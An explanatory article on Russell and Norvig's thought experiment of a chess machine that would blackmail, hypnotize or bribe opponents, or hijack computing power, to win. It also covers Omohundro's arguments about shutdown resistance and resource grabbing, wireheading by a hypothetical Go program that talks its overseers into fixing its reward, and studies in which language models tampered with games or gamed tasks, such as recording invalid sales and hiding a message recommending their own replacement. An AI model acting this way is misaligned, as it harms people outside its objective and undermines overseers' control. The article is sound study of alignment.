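# Russell and Norvig's chess machine that would do anything to win

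## What the textbook says about the chess machine

The chess machine is a short thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) whose makers gave it a single aim, to win at chess. It comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the dominant university textbook on AI. Russell and Norvig ask what such a machine would do if it could also think about, and act on, the world away from the board. They suggest it might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, bribe spectators to rustle while the opponent is trying to think, or grab more computing power for itself. They regard this behavior as what the makers asked for, not as a fault in the machine.

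All of this is in one paragraph and a footnote, within the first five pages of a book of more than a thousand. The paragraph first appeared in the fourth edition, which came out in 2020 with a copyright date of 2021. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Norvig was a director of research at Google at the time.

### Rational agents and their objectives

The paragraph uses a few terms that Russell and Norvig define just before it. They begin the book by asking what AI is and consider four answers: acting like a human, thinking like a human, thinking rationally and acting rationally. They choose the last. They define an agent as something that acts, and a rational agent as one that acts to get the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it cannot be sure what its actions will lead to.

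The designers, not the agent, decide what counts as "best" when they give the machine an objective, which may be a goal to reach, a score to raise or a reward to maximize. For a chess machine whose only objective is to win, the best expected outcome is the highest probability of a win.

Russell and Norvig call this way of building AI the standard model. People specify the objective in full, and the machine optimizes for it. They apply the name well beyond AI, to other fields where someone fixes in advance the quantity to be optimized. Control engineers minimize a cost function, statisticians minimize a loss, operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards, and economists maximize utility.

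Russell and Norvig add that in any complicated setting, finding the perfectly optimal action takes too much computation. Real agents must therefore settle for what the textbook calls limited rationality, which means acting as well as they can in the time they have. This explains one item on the chess machine's list, because an agent that lacks the computation to find the best move has a use for more computation.

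### From chess to the car and back to chess

Russell and Norvig open Section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", by granting that the standard model has been a useful guide for the field from the beginning. But they call it "probably not the right model in the long run" because it assumes that people can give the machine a complete objective.

The textbook first uses chess as an example where the assumption holds. Like finding the shortest route between two points, chess is an artificial task that "comes with an objective built in". The rules of chess define what counts as winning.

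Russell and Norvig contrast the chess machine with a self-driving car. Telling the car to reach its destination safely is not enough, because driving always carries some risk from other drivers or failing parts, and a car that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. The designers have to decide how much danger to accept for how much progress. They also have to decide how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake and steer for the passenger's comfort. Russell and Norvig think such questions are hard to answer in advance, particularly where robots and people share a space.

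Here Russell and Norvig name the value alignment problem, the problem of making the objective people put into a machine agree with what people really prefer. For most of the field's history, this problem was easy to fix. A researcher who gave a program the wrong objective in a laboratory or a simulation could reset it, correct the objective and run it again. Nobody can do that with a capable system already at work in the world, where the wrong objective does damage before anyone corrects it. They add that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the damage will be.

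After the car, Russell and Norvig return to "the apparently unproblematic example of chess", which they had set aside as safe two paragraphs earlier. People struggle to write down the car's objective, but they have written down the objective of chess exactly, and it still causes trouble because the rules define a win and cover almost nothing else that people care about. Winning is therefore misspecified too, since it leaves out things the designers would have insisted on had they thought of them. It seemed complete only as long as the machine could do nothing except move pieces.

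### The wording of the paragraph

The example requires a machine intelligent enough to "reason and act beyond the confines of the chessboard". An ordinary chess program considers positions and outputs moves, but it has no representation of the opponent as a person with secrets and no way to use those secrets. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, could not have bribed anybody. The cover of the fourth edition shows the final position of the game that completed that victory.

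Given the condition, Russell and Norvig write that the machine "might attempt to increase its chances of winning" through "ruses" such as hypnotizing or blackmailing its opponent, or "bribing the audience to make rustling noises during ...". The list is half comic and moves from the sinister to the petty. The rustling is still a good example, because it would shift the odds only slightly, and a machine whose only goal is to improve its odds has no reason to turn down a slight improvement.

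The fourth ruse, given in a separate sentence, is that the machine might also try to "hijack additional computing power". Hypnosis, blackmail and rustling work only on a human opponent, but extra computing power would also help against another computer. It would help a machine with a quite different objective as well.

Russell and Norvig call these behaviors "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective for the machine". They expect some readers to call them "unintelligent" or "insane". But by their definition of a rational agent, the machine is doing well because it has found actions that raise its expected score, so any mistake was made by the people who chose the score.

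Russell and Norvig cautiously suggest what the machine "might attempt", then make the much bolder claim that this behavior is a "logical consequence" of its objective. They do not spell out the steps from the first claim to the second. They go on to say that nobody can foresee every way a machine with a fixed objective might misbehave, and they propose machines that are uncertain about what people want.

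### Human players got there first

The footnote to the sentence about hypnosis, blackmail and bribery quotes advice from 1561: "Always place the board so the sun is in your opponent's eyes." Russell and Norvig credit it to Ruy López, the Spanish cleric whose treatise of that year is one of the landmarks of Renaissance writing on chess, according to the Ken Whyld Association's *Ruy López de Segura*.

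The same advice had already appeared in a book that Luis Ramírez de Lucena published in about 1497. Edward Winter quotes the original Spanish in *Chess Cunning, Gamesmanship and Skulduggery*. Lucena tells the player to seat the opponent facing the light, "que es una grande vantaja" (which is a great advantage). An English version in Clermont Chess Club's *Tournament Players PROTIP* (2016) has two more tips. A player using a single candle at night should keep it on the left, where it will not trouble the eyes, and it is best to play an opponent who has just eaten and drunk freely. The grandmaster Raymond Keene, in TheArticle's *Gamesmanship and hypnosis in chess*, attributes the tip about food and drink to López. Either López repeated Lucena or later writers have confused the two men.

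Hypnosis also has a history in chess, though a much shakier one. In 1959 eight players met in a tournament to decide who would challenge for the world championship. Mikhail Tal, who was leading, had a stare that people remarked on. ChessBase's *The Candidates Tournaments 1959 and 1962* quotes Yuri Averbakh, who was assisting Tal, describing Tal's eyes as "burning with an unquenchable fire". Pal Benko wore dark glasses to his last-round game against Tal to keep the stare out, but they didn't help. By Keene's account, Benko soon had a losing position and escaped only because Tal needed just a draw to take first place. Benko finished last in the tournament, so his score against Tal, three losses and that draw, hardly needs hypnosis to explain it.

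The most notorious accusation dates from the 1978 world championship match in Baguio, in the Philippines, where Viktor Korchnoi, who had defected from the Soviet Union, challenged Anatoly Karpov. Korchnoi accused Dr Vladimir Zukhar, a member of Karpov's delegation who sat in the audience, of disrupting his thinking by telepathic attack, as Keene (2015) recounts in *Hypnotism*. The officials eventually had to rule on which rows Zukhar could sit in. Keene was Korchnoi's chief assistant at the match and had every reason to back the charge, but in TheArticle he calls the hypnosis "bogus" and says that Korchnoi needed better chess strategy. *Edward Winter's Chess Explorations (86)*, a 2012 column on the subject, opens with a warning that hard facts about hypnotism in chess are almost impossible to separate from flimsy claims. Both episodes are best read as evidence of what players feared. Still,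 Zukhar put Korchnoi off merely by sitting in the front rows, which is not far from what the textbook's rustling audience does.

Winter's collection also includes better-attested tricks. In Havana in 1965, the Czech grandmaster Luděk Pachman had a hopeless position against Zbigniew Doda and more than an hour left for thirteen moves. He saw one trap, which would work only if the key move looked like a hurried blunder. He sat at the board for an hour thinking about anything but chess, let his clock run down to three minutes, and then moved fast. Doda glanced at the clock, fell into the trap within thirty seconds and lost. (Pachman told the story twice, with slightly different numbers.) Pachman broke no rule, but his hour of pretended thought was meant to mislead Doda and had no effect on the position on the board.

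The fourth ruse, getting extra computing power, also has a human parallel. Tournament games used to break off for the night, and players were supposed to analyze the unfinished position on their own. Winter quotes the memoirs of J. Platz, who says Edward Lasker would "show" an interesting endgame to Emanuel Lasker, the former world champion. According to Platz, Emanuel analyzed it thoroughly and never learned that it came from one of Edward's unfinished games. In his own book on chess, Edward Lasker called asking stronger players about such positions "just plain cheating".

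These cases make the textbook's list somewhat plausible, since people with far weaker motives than the machine's have tried milder versions of the tactics. The comparison is limited, though, because a machine whose sole objective is winning has no capacity for shame, while Lasker was ashamed enough of the practice to condemn it in print.

### What the third edition had instead

The third edition, from 2010, contains no such paragraph. Its opening section ends with rational agents and limited rationality, then goes straight to the history of the field. In the first chapter, Russell and Norvig write only one sentence on the subject, that making sure AI is friendly to humans is "also a concern". *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it from page 27. The rest of the discussion is in Chapter 26, which lists six risks of AI. The sixth is the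 end of the human race, and the earlier ones include unemployment and too much leisure.

Russell and Norvig mention a chess program, but they credit the idea to the researcher Steve Omohundro, who "hypothesizes that even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society". They also cite a suggestion by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, that a program built to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself supercomputers. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, reproduces the lines. The fourth ruse in the 2020 paragraph looks like a small domestic version of Minsky's story. Omohundro kept working with the chess example. Cision's *Chess robots to cause Judgment Day?*, a publisher's announcement from 2014, shows him using a chess robot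 to counter the roboticists' usual reassurance, "We can always unplug it!"

When the fourth edition came out, the LessWrong post *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem* (2020) noted that Russell and Norvig now stated the worry themselves, at the front of the book, whereas they had previously surveyed other people's views. The post is right about the chess example but slightly overstates the change in the rest of the book. In 2010 they had already written, in their own voice, that "specifying the right utility function" is not easy. Their example was a machine told to minimize human suffering, whose best option would be to end the human race, since people would find ways to suffer even in paradise.

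The textbook's account of the danger also changed. In 2010 Russell and Norvig thought the most serious risk came from a system that learns to behave in ways nobody intended, and they concluded that the chess program needs safeguards if it is allowed to "learn and alter itself". In the fourth edition, the problem is the objective the machine starts with and keeps, so the machine can be dangerous without altering itself.

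Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that in 2010 the people who worried about superhuman AI were mostly outsiders to the field. By 2013 he had come to think that the question belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. Accordingly, Russell and Norvig say in the preface to the fourth edition that they no longer assume an objective that is "fixed and known by the AI system". But they admit in the first chapter that almost all of the book's technical material still belongs to the standard model.

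## Why a machine told only to win would cheat

The argument that Russell and Norvig leave readers to work out needs four premises:

1. The machine can model and affect the world beyond the board.
2. Some action out there raises its chance of winning.
3. Nothing but winning counts.
4. The machine picks the action that best serves its objective.

If all four premises are true, the machine will do something outside the game. If it only played good chess, it would be passing over an action that would win more often and has no drawback by its own objective, which premise 4 rules out. The premises do not determine which ruse it will choose, or whether that ruse is on the textbook's list, which may be why Russell and Norvig write only that the machine "might" try hypnosis or blackmail.

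The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Ordinary chess programs don't meet the first premise, so the discussion below is about a machine that does.

### An invented example

Suppose, for illustration, that a win is worth 1 to the machine and anything else, including a draw, is worth 0. If an action leads to a win with probability p, its expected score is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or p. The machine therefore ranks its options only by their chance of winning.

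| Course of action | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Fair play | 0.60 |
| Bribing the audience | 0.68 |
| Taking extra computing power | 0.75 |
| Blackmailing the opponent | 0.95 |

The machine chooses blackmail. This doesn't require malice, because the machine ranks its options without counting the opponent's distress.

If there is a 10% risk that the arbiter discovers the blackmail and the machine forfeits the game, its chance of winning by blackmail falls to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is still higher than for any other option in the table. The risk would have to exceed about 21% before extra computing power became the better choice, and about 37% before fair play beat blackmail. Punishment can deter such a machine, but only by lowering its chance of winning, and a machine that got better at hiding the blackmail would raise that chance again.

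If the designers ban blackmail outright, the machine turns to its next-best option, acquiring extra computing power, at 0.75. If they ban that too, it bribes the audience. It plays fair only if they ban every action that beats 0.60, including those they haven't thought of.

If the machine is already strong enough to win 99.9% of its games by fair play, a ruse can raise its chance of winning by at most 0.1 percentage points. A machine that maximizes its chance of winning would still use a ruse that helped and had no downside, however small the gain. But a ruse with a 0.2% risk of forfeit would leave it with at most a 99.8% chance of winning, so fair play would be better.

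In their textbook, Russell and Norvig seem to have a human opponent in mind, since hypnosis and rustling work only on humans. But premise 2 is weakest against a human. Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, and a machine clever enough to plan a blackmail would presumably beat any human at the board. The premise is much safer if the opponent is an equally strong machine, against which extra computing power could decide the game.

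### Harm, resources and false results

Leaving human interests out of a machine's objective is one way to choose it badly, and it leads to the hypnosis, blackmail and bribery on the textbook's list. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates this with a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot would have reason to stop anyone who kept trying to unplug it, and nothing in its objective would count against murdering them.

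Taking computing power is an example of seeking resources as an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. It also harms people whose interests the objective leaves out. A rule protecting the opponent would not stop it, because more computing power would help with almost any objective.

Omohundro (2007) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies. He presented the paper in March 2008 at a conference in Memphis, where an earlier speaker, Ron Arkin, had talked about the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess machines could do harm. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) says that a carelessly designed chess robot would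 resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" because more space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal. In the 2013 version, the robot also has a motive to rob banks, because it needs money for chess books and tutors.

Omohundro's robot has more reason to do all this than a machine built to win a single game, which has no reason to stay switched on or collect more resources once that game is over. The robot's objective is never complete, so it always needs to do both for the next game.

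Omohundro's talk includes a form of cheating that the textbook does not, falsifying the result. It describes a robot that keeps an internal count of the games it has won. If its objective is to make that count as large as possible, it can raise the number without playing, a form of what researchers call wireheading. Omohundro proposes defining the objective by what people want to happen in the world, in this case real victories, rather than by the record of them. That would not prevent the ruses, because the machine that blackmails its opponent still wins a real game by legal moves, and a more accurate definition of victory would not change its reasons for blackmail.

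### Does a cheat really win?

A chess player might object that a cheat has not won at all. The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the classic version of this argument in *What Is a Game?* (1967), which holds that the goal of a game cannot be separated from its rules. A golfer who lies about the score may get the trophy but has not won the game. In *The Elements of Sport* (1973), Suits also distinguished winning from the state of affairs that players try to bring about, such as the other boxer lying on the floor for a count of ten. Shooting the other boxer would bring about that state but would not win the match, because winning requires bringing it about by permitted means. So if the machine's objective really is to win, cheating cannot serve it, and premise 2 is false.

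This works against a machine that moves its bishop like a knight, but less well against the textbook's ruses, which don't involve illegal moves. Under the Laws of Chess approved by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a player who gives checkmate with a legal move wins, and the game ends at once. A player who resigns almost always loses. A blackmailed opponent who resigns or allows checkmate has therefore lost.

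FIDE does forbid such behavior, but in its competition rules, which it keeps separate from the basic rules of play. FIDE's *Article 11* prohibits distracting or annoying the opponent "in any manner whatsoever" and mentions bringing a source of noise into the playing area, so the rustling audience is clearly illegal. A breach leads to a penalty, and a player who persistently refuses to comply with the Laws loses the game. The machine would weigh this risk against the gain, like the 10% chance of forfeit in the example.

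Suits accepts that players can break some rules and still be playing the game. In hockey, for instance, players sometimes break a rule and take the fixed penalty because the advantage is worth it. Wolf-Root (2018), in *Pre-Game Cheating and Playing the Game*, defends Suits by separating such rules from the constitutive rules, which determine what counts as a move in the game. Others reject Suits's claim that cheats cannot win. Wolf-Root quotes the philosopher David Papineau, who thinks this claim "gives philosophy a bad name".

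Suits also describes a human counterpart to the chess machine. A child crawls onto a racetrack in front of a driver, who can avoid the child only by leaving the track and being disqualified. The driver runs the child over. Suits finds this repugnant but insists that the driver is still playing the game, and more wholeheartedly than an ordinary driver would. By the same reasoning, a chess machine that ruins its opponent's life between legal moves is still playing chess.

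A stricter reading of Suits makes the objection stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020), Suits requires players to accept the rules for the sake of playing. Someone who would break them whenever nobody would notice is not really playing, even if the opportunity never comes. A machine whose only objective is the result could never win in this sense. To make that possible, its designers would have to put respect for the rules into its objective, and then premise 3 would no longer hold. Even then, the machine could take over other people's computers the night before a game, because the rules of chess do not protect the owners.

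### Would anyone leave out the safeguards?

Another reply is that no competent engineer would build such a machine. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued this in a 2019 exchange with Russell, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell had described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If there is any chance that a person in the model will switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person by pressing a button, the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing it.

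LeCun answered that designers would put "safeguard terms" into the objective and add more whenever unexpected behavior appeared. He compared building a powerful machine without them to building a car without brakes. The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best plan. He argued that unless the robot is all-powerful, attacking people could make it less likely to succeed, because they may retaliate. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the model as defined, which is true, but the model contains nobody who could retaliate. Zador's point matters for real machines for the same reason that the risk of forfeit matters in the chess example.

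The AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do so all the time, and gave the example of social media systems built to maximize clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example also partly supports LeCun, because the company noticed the problem and changed the objective.

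Suppose the designers add a safeguard that subtracts a penalty from the chess machine's score whenever it uses blackmail. A penalty of 0.10 leaves blackmail at 0.85, still the best option. A penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 0.70, and the machine takes extra computing power instead. To make it play fair, the designers must give every ruse a penalty greater than its advantage over fair play. Even then, a ruse they had overlooked would be the best option with only a 61% chance of winning. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, argued more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to the objective, and that there is strong pressure to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

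For chess, a simple solution is to penalize heavily anything the machine does except move pieces. LeCun is right that a sensible designer would do something like this. But it wouldn't work for a machine that has to act in the world to do its job, such as the textbook's self-driving car, whose designers would again have to list what to penalize. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the debate, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

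### What language models do when told to win

Premise 4 is true of the textbook's machine by definition, because the machine is a rational agent. Omohundro argued that real systems would come to behave this way too, because inconsistent preferences waste time and energy. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. An AI able to improve itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, objects that the claim about AIs in general needs further assumptions. It offers humans as a possible counterexample, since they do not maximize expected utility and rarely try to become more rational.

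Language models offer a more direct, though imperfect, test. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of noughts and crosses to three of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's r1. The model had to move in a hopeless position, where the opponent had two ways to complete a line and the model could block only one. The description also made clear that the model could tamper with the game. Malmqvist varied the instructions and recorded what each model said it would do. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the model chose to break the rules.

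| Instruction | o1 | o3-mini | r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its aim is to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Winning is the only thing it wants, and it will do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| It always finds a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| It never considers a move that would lead to losing | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models could not win by playing fairly, so by premises 3 and 4 they should have cheated whenever their aim was to win. But when Malmqvist told them only to win, they nearly always made a legal move and accepted defeat. Apparently they did not treat winning as the only thing that counted. When the instructions said that only winning counted, they cheated far more often, which fits the textbook's argument. However, the change in goal may not explain all of the increase, because telling a model that it "will do anything" also gives it permission to cheat. Asking for creativity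 increased cheating even more, without making winning the sole objective.

The last instruction, which told the models never to consider a losing move, produced a different kind of failure. The models quit the game in 51 to 66% of replies, which satisfies the instruction's wording but is something few people would want from a player.

These were single replies to a hypothetical situation from models that are now old. Malmqvist acknowledges that models might behave differently in a real environment, and that describing the opportunities to tamper may have prompted them to consider tampering. Most of the cheating consisted of changing the recorded position, which is closer to falsifying the result than to the textbook's ruses. Only about 2% of all replies involved weakening the opponent, the tactic closest to hypnosis.

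Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested a wider range of tasks. They built eight settings that allowed specification gaming, in which a model scores well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a sales agent that had missed its quota could record invalid sales. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending a replacement for the assistant. Every leading model they tested gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also mention earlier experiments that found similar behavior in chess, though only in a single toy setting.

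Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems, many of them in mathematics and programming. The rate of specification gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The smallest increase was in a pair whose starting model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was much larger on programming tasks (301%) than on the others (43%). This is better evidence for Russell and Norvig's worry than Malmqvist's prompts are, because the change came from training a model to score well, without anyone telling it to win at any cost. Explicitly telling the models not to exploit a task, or letting them give up on it, reduced the gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

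Among the leading models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 gamed the tasks most often and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. But Anthropic trained the Claude models to do much more than win, so their lower rates are weak evidence about a machine told only to win.

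## The same argument in Human Compatible, and Russell's remedy

Russell had already argued against the standard model in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that came out a year before the fourth edition. He sets out the danger in Chapter 5, "Overly Intelligent AI", and works through a remedy in Chapter 8, "Provably Beneficial AI". Chapter 8 also has the closest parallel to the chess machine, a Go program that cheats in a different way.

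### King Midas and the cup of coffee

On page 137, Russell calls the trouble with the standard model the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. The designers of the chess machine make the same mistake when they ask only for wins. Some of Russell's other examples are deadly. On page 138, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs.

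Russell explains on pages 139 and 140 that when an objective leaves out something people care about, the best solution often pushes that thing to an extreme value. A passenger who asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible is driven at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car swerves through traffic instead. Engineers can catch many such failures in simulators and test drives, but Russell sees no way to simulate a superintelligent system with global reach, or to try again if it fails. He therefore considers it very hard, "and perhaps impossible", to rule out every disastrous route to an objective in advance. In the textbook, Russell and Norvig call it impossible.

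The coffee robot from the debate with LeCun appears on pages 140 and 141 of Human Compatible, where Russell explains that it would resist shutdown because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". On page 142 he adds computing power, algorithms and knowledge to the list of instrumental goals. The textbook's chess machine also seeks computing power, in the fourth of its ruses.

Russell's discussion on page 139 also applies to the other ruses. A machine can change what people do by changing their circumstances, for instance by offering money or pointing a gun, or by changing what they believe and want. Russell thinks money and threats tend to be expensive and difficult for a computer, while influencing beliefs is much easier for a machine that is in contact with people for hours every day. By that reasoning, bribery and blackmail are harder for the chess machine than hypnosis, which sounds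 the most far-fetched but is closest to what Russell expects.

### A Go program that finds out about people

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in 2016, gets a reward of +1 for each win. On pages 206 to 208, Russell explains that it can't collect the reward without winning, partly because its designers have artificially separated it from the rest of the world and partly because it is not very intelligent. Its world consists of 361 points, each empty or holding a stone, and its only action is to place a stone on an empty point. It has no information about the computer it runs on or the code that decides who has won.

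Russell then imagines a more intelligent version, AlphaGo++. In training, AlphaGo plays against a near-copy of itself, so it wins only about half its games however good it gets. AlphaGo++ could get around this limit. It concludes that there is more to the world than the board, because the board alone leaves too much unexplained, such as where its opponent's moves come from. It experiments to work out how its computer and code operate, and infers that other beings must exist. It tries out patterns of stones to see whether anyone can interpret them, builds up a language, and finally persuades the people outside to set its reward permanently to +1.

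This is wireheading. The term comes from experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their brains. The rats pressed it until they collapsed, without stopping to eat or drink.

The chess machine blackmails its opponent because it still aims to win games and a resignation is a real win, so it isn't wireheading. AlphaGo++ would instead put pressure on whoever controls its reward, since it has no further use for games or opponents once that reward is fixed at +1. Russell thinks the real problem arises when people supply the reward by giving feedback on an AI system's behavior. The system then has a reason to control those people and force them to give it top marks.

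Russell and Norvig call the chess machine's ruses "a logical consequence" of its objective. In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses the same phrase about wireheading, in which a machine hijacks its own reward signal. He says it follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. His solution is to treat the signal as a report on the true reward. Russell (2017) gives the same solution in conference slides, where he says that a machine that hijacks the signal only loses information. Like Omohundro's proposal to count only real victories, Russell's solution would not stop the blackmail unless the designers also changed the machine's objective from winning to what people want.

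### Can a chess program get off the board?

Both stories depend on a machine that can act outside the game. Jan Broersen of Utrecht University disputes that premise in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post criticizing Omohundro. Broersen doubts that a chess program has goals, because the goals belong to the people who designed its search, but accepts talk of its goals as a useful shorthand. Broersen's main objection is that the program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions and moves it searches. More computing power lets the program search that space better, but cannot make it look for tactics elsewhere.

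Broersen is right about ordinary chess programs, and Russell and Norvig don't disagree, because their example assumes a machine that can act beyond the chessboard. Broersen anticipates this reply and says it begs the question, but concedes that a program whose tactics include actions outside chess would find the ones Omohundro describes. Broersen adds that nobody who teaches chess to a military drone should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

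The objection is stronger against AlphaGo++. A program that represents only the 361 points of a Go board cannot form a hypothesis about people, however fast it runs. Russell avoids this problem by assuming that AlphaGo++ has a different design, closer to that of a human-level AI, and his argument depends mostly on that assumption. AlphaGo's narrow range of actions would not be enough to confine it, because people can see its stones and a pattern of stones could carry a message. But AlphaGo has no representation of the people who would read the message.

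Social media recommendation systems meet half of the textbook's condition that the machine can "reason and act" beyond the board. Russell says that they cannot reason about human behavior and have no meaningful knowledge that humans exist (p. 139), but that their choices change what people prefer (p. 8). Language models working as agents can meet both halves, at least in part, because they have learned a lot about people from text and can send messages, run programs and edit files. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) also places the danger at the point where systems move from artificial environments, such as the simulated Go board, into the real world.

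Even for a system that meets the condition, "its objective is to win" may be a poor description. Russell admits on pages 209 and 210 that saying AlphaGo "has the purpose of winning" is an oversimplification. When AlphaGo calculates that its opponent has a winning strategy, it picks moves more or less at random instead of looking for the trickiest one, because it assumes that its opponent will play perfectly. Pachman was trying much harder to win in the hopeless game against Doda. AlphaGo also makes mistakes, and Russell points out that a machine built to give its opponent an exciting game might behave identically.

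Russell prefers to describe AlphaGo as the result of an imperfect training process in which winning was the reward. Stories that suppose a robot has some purpose help build intuition, but they cannot lead to theorems about real machines. This applies to the chess machine too, because the conclusion that it would resort to ruses follows only if it is an ideal rational agent.

### What a person means by "win"

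Russell's remedy starts with how a machine should understand an order. In his example on pages 203 to 205, Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and sends her robot to fetch coffee. The station has none. The robot treats the order as a goal it must reach no matter what, so it goes to a town two hundred miles away and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee.

A well-designed robot would treat the order as evidence that Harriet would rather have coffee than no coffee if nothing else changes. She presumably also believes there is coffee nearby at a reasonable price, or she would not have asked. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs $22, the robot should probably tell her so before doing anything else.

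A machine could interpret the order "win" the same way. The person giving the order prefers a win to a loss if nothing else changes, but blackmail changes much more than the result of the game. The person also presumably believes that the machine can win by playing chess. If the opponent is too strong, the machine is in the same position as the robot at the gas station and should report that it will probably lose. In Malmqvist's experiment, where no legal move could save the game, an honest report would have been more useful than a doctored board.

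Another of Russell's examples, on page 218, is even closer to chess. Harriet wants to climb Everest. A robot could carry her to the summit, but she would object because that would take away the challenge and the joy of succeeding at something difficult. Many people who want to win at chess want that experience too, and they cannot get it by beating a blackmailed opponent.

Russell argues against the simpler remedy of adding prohibitions. The logician Moshe Vardi suggested telling the robot to fetch the coffee without disabling its off switch. Russell replies on page 203 that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. His loophole principle is that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally be unable to write rules that stop it. This is also why banning the chess machine's ruses one by one doesn't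 work. Russell argues that the best way to control a machine is to make sure it wants to defer to people, just as the best way to prevent tax avoidance is to make sure the taxpayer wants to pay.

### What asking is worth

Russell makes the idea precise with assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The best-known one is about an off switch. Suppose the chess machine could take over the idle computers in its owner's office for the evening. The owner might be pleased with the stronger play, or furious about the ruined backups. Given the machine's information, the plan's value to the owner is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. These numbers come from Russell's own example on pages 197 to 199, where the plan is to book an expensive hotel.

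The machine can do one of three things:

- **Act at once.** The expected value is the midpoint of the range, 10.
- **Switch itself off.** The plan goes no further, and the value is 0.
- **Explain the plan and let the owner decide.** There is a 40% chance that the plan is bad for the owner, who then switches the machine off, for a value of 0. There is a 60% chance that it is good, with an average value of 30, and the owner lets it go ahead. The expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

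Asking is the best choice. It is worth 8 more than acting at once, because the owner can prevent a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20. The textbook's chess machine gains nothing by asking, because the owner's refusal could only deprive it of a useful move.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that asking is never worse than the alternatives if the person decides rationally. Asking is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

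This protects the owner but not necessarily the opponent. On page 215, Russell imagines a robot that is loyal only to Harriet and delays another person's plane so that she can keep a dinner date. Likewise, an owner who didn't mind blackmail would approve it, and a loyal chess machine would go ahead. Russell concludes on page 217 that machines must also take other people's preferences into account. In the chess example, those people would include the opponent and the audience.

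### When the machine stops asking

The advantage of asking shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. In the table, the plan's average value stays at 10 while the range narrows. The last column shows how often the owner could make the wrong decision before asking became worse than acting at once, assuming mistakes are equally likely whatever is at stake.

| Possible value to the owner | Act at once | Ask | Advantage of asking | Tolerable error rate |
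|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 10% |
| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In the last row the machine is certain that the plan is good, so any chance of a mistaken refusal is a reason not to ask. Not asking is sometimes right. Russell's example on page 200 is a self-driving car that should not let a naughty two-year-old switch it off on the freeway. But adults make mistakes too, and Russell told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that human behavior is so far from rational that inferring people's true preferences from it could be very hard. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

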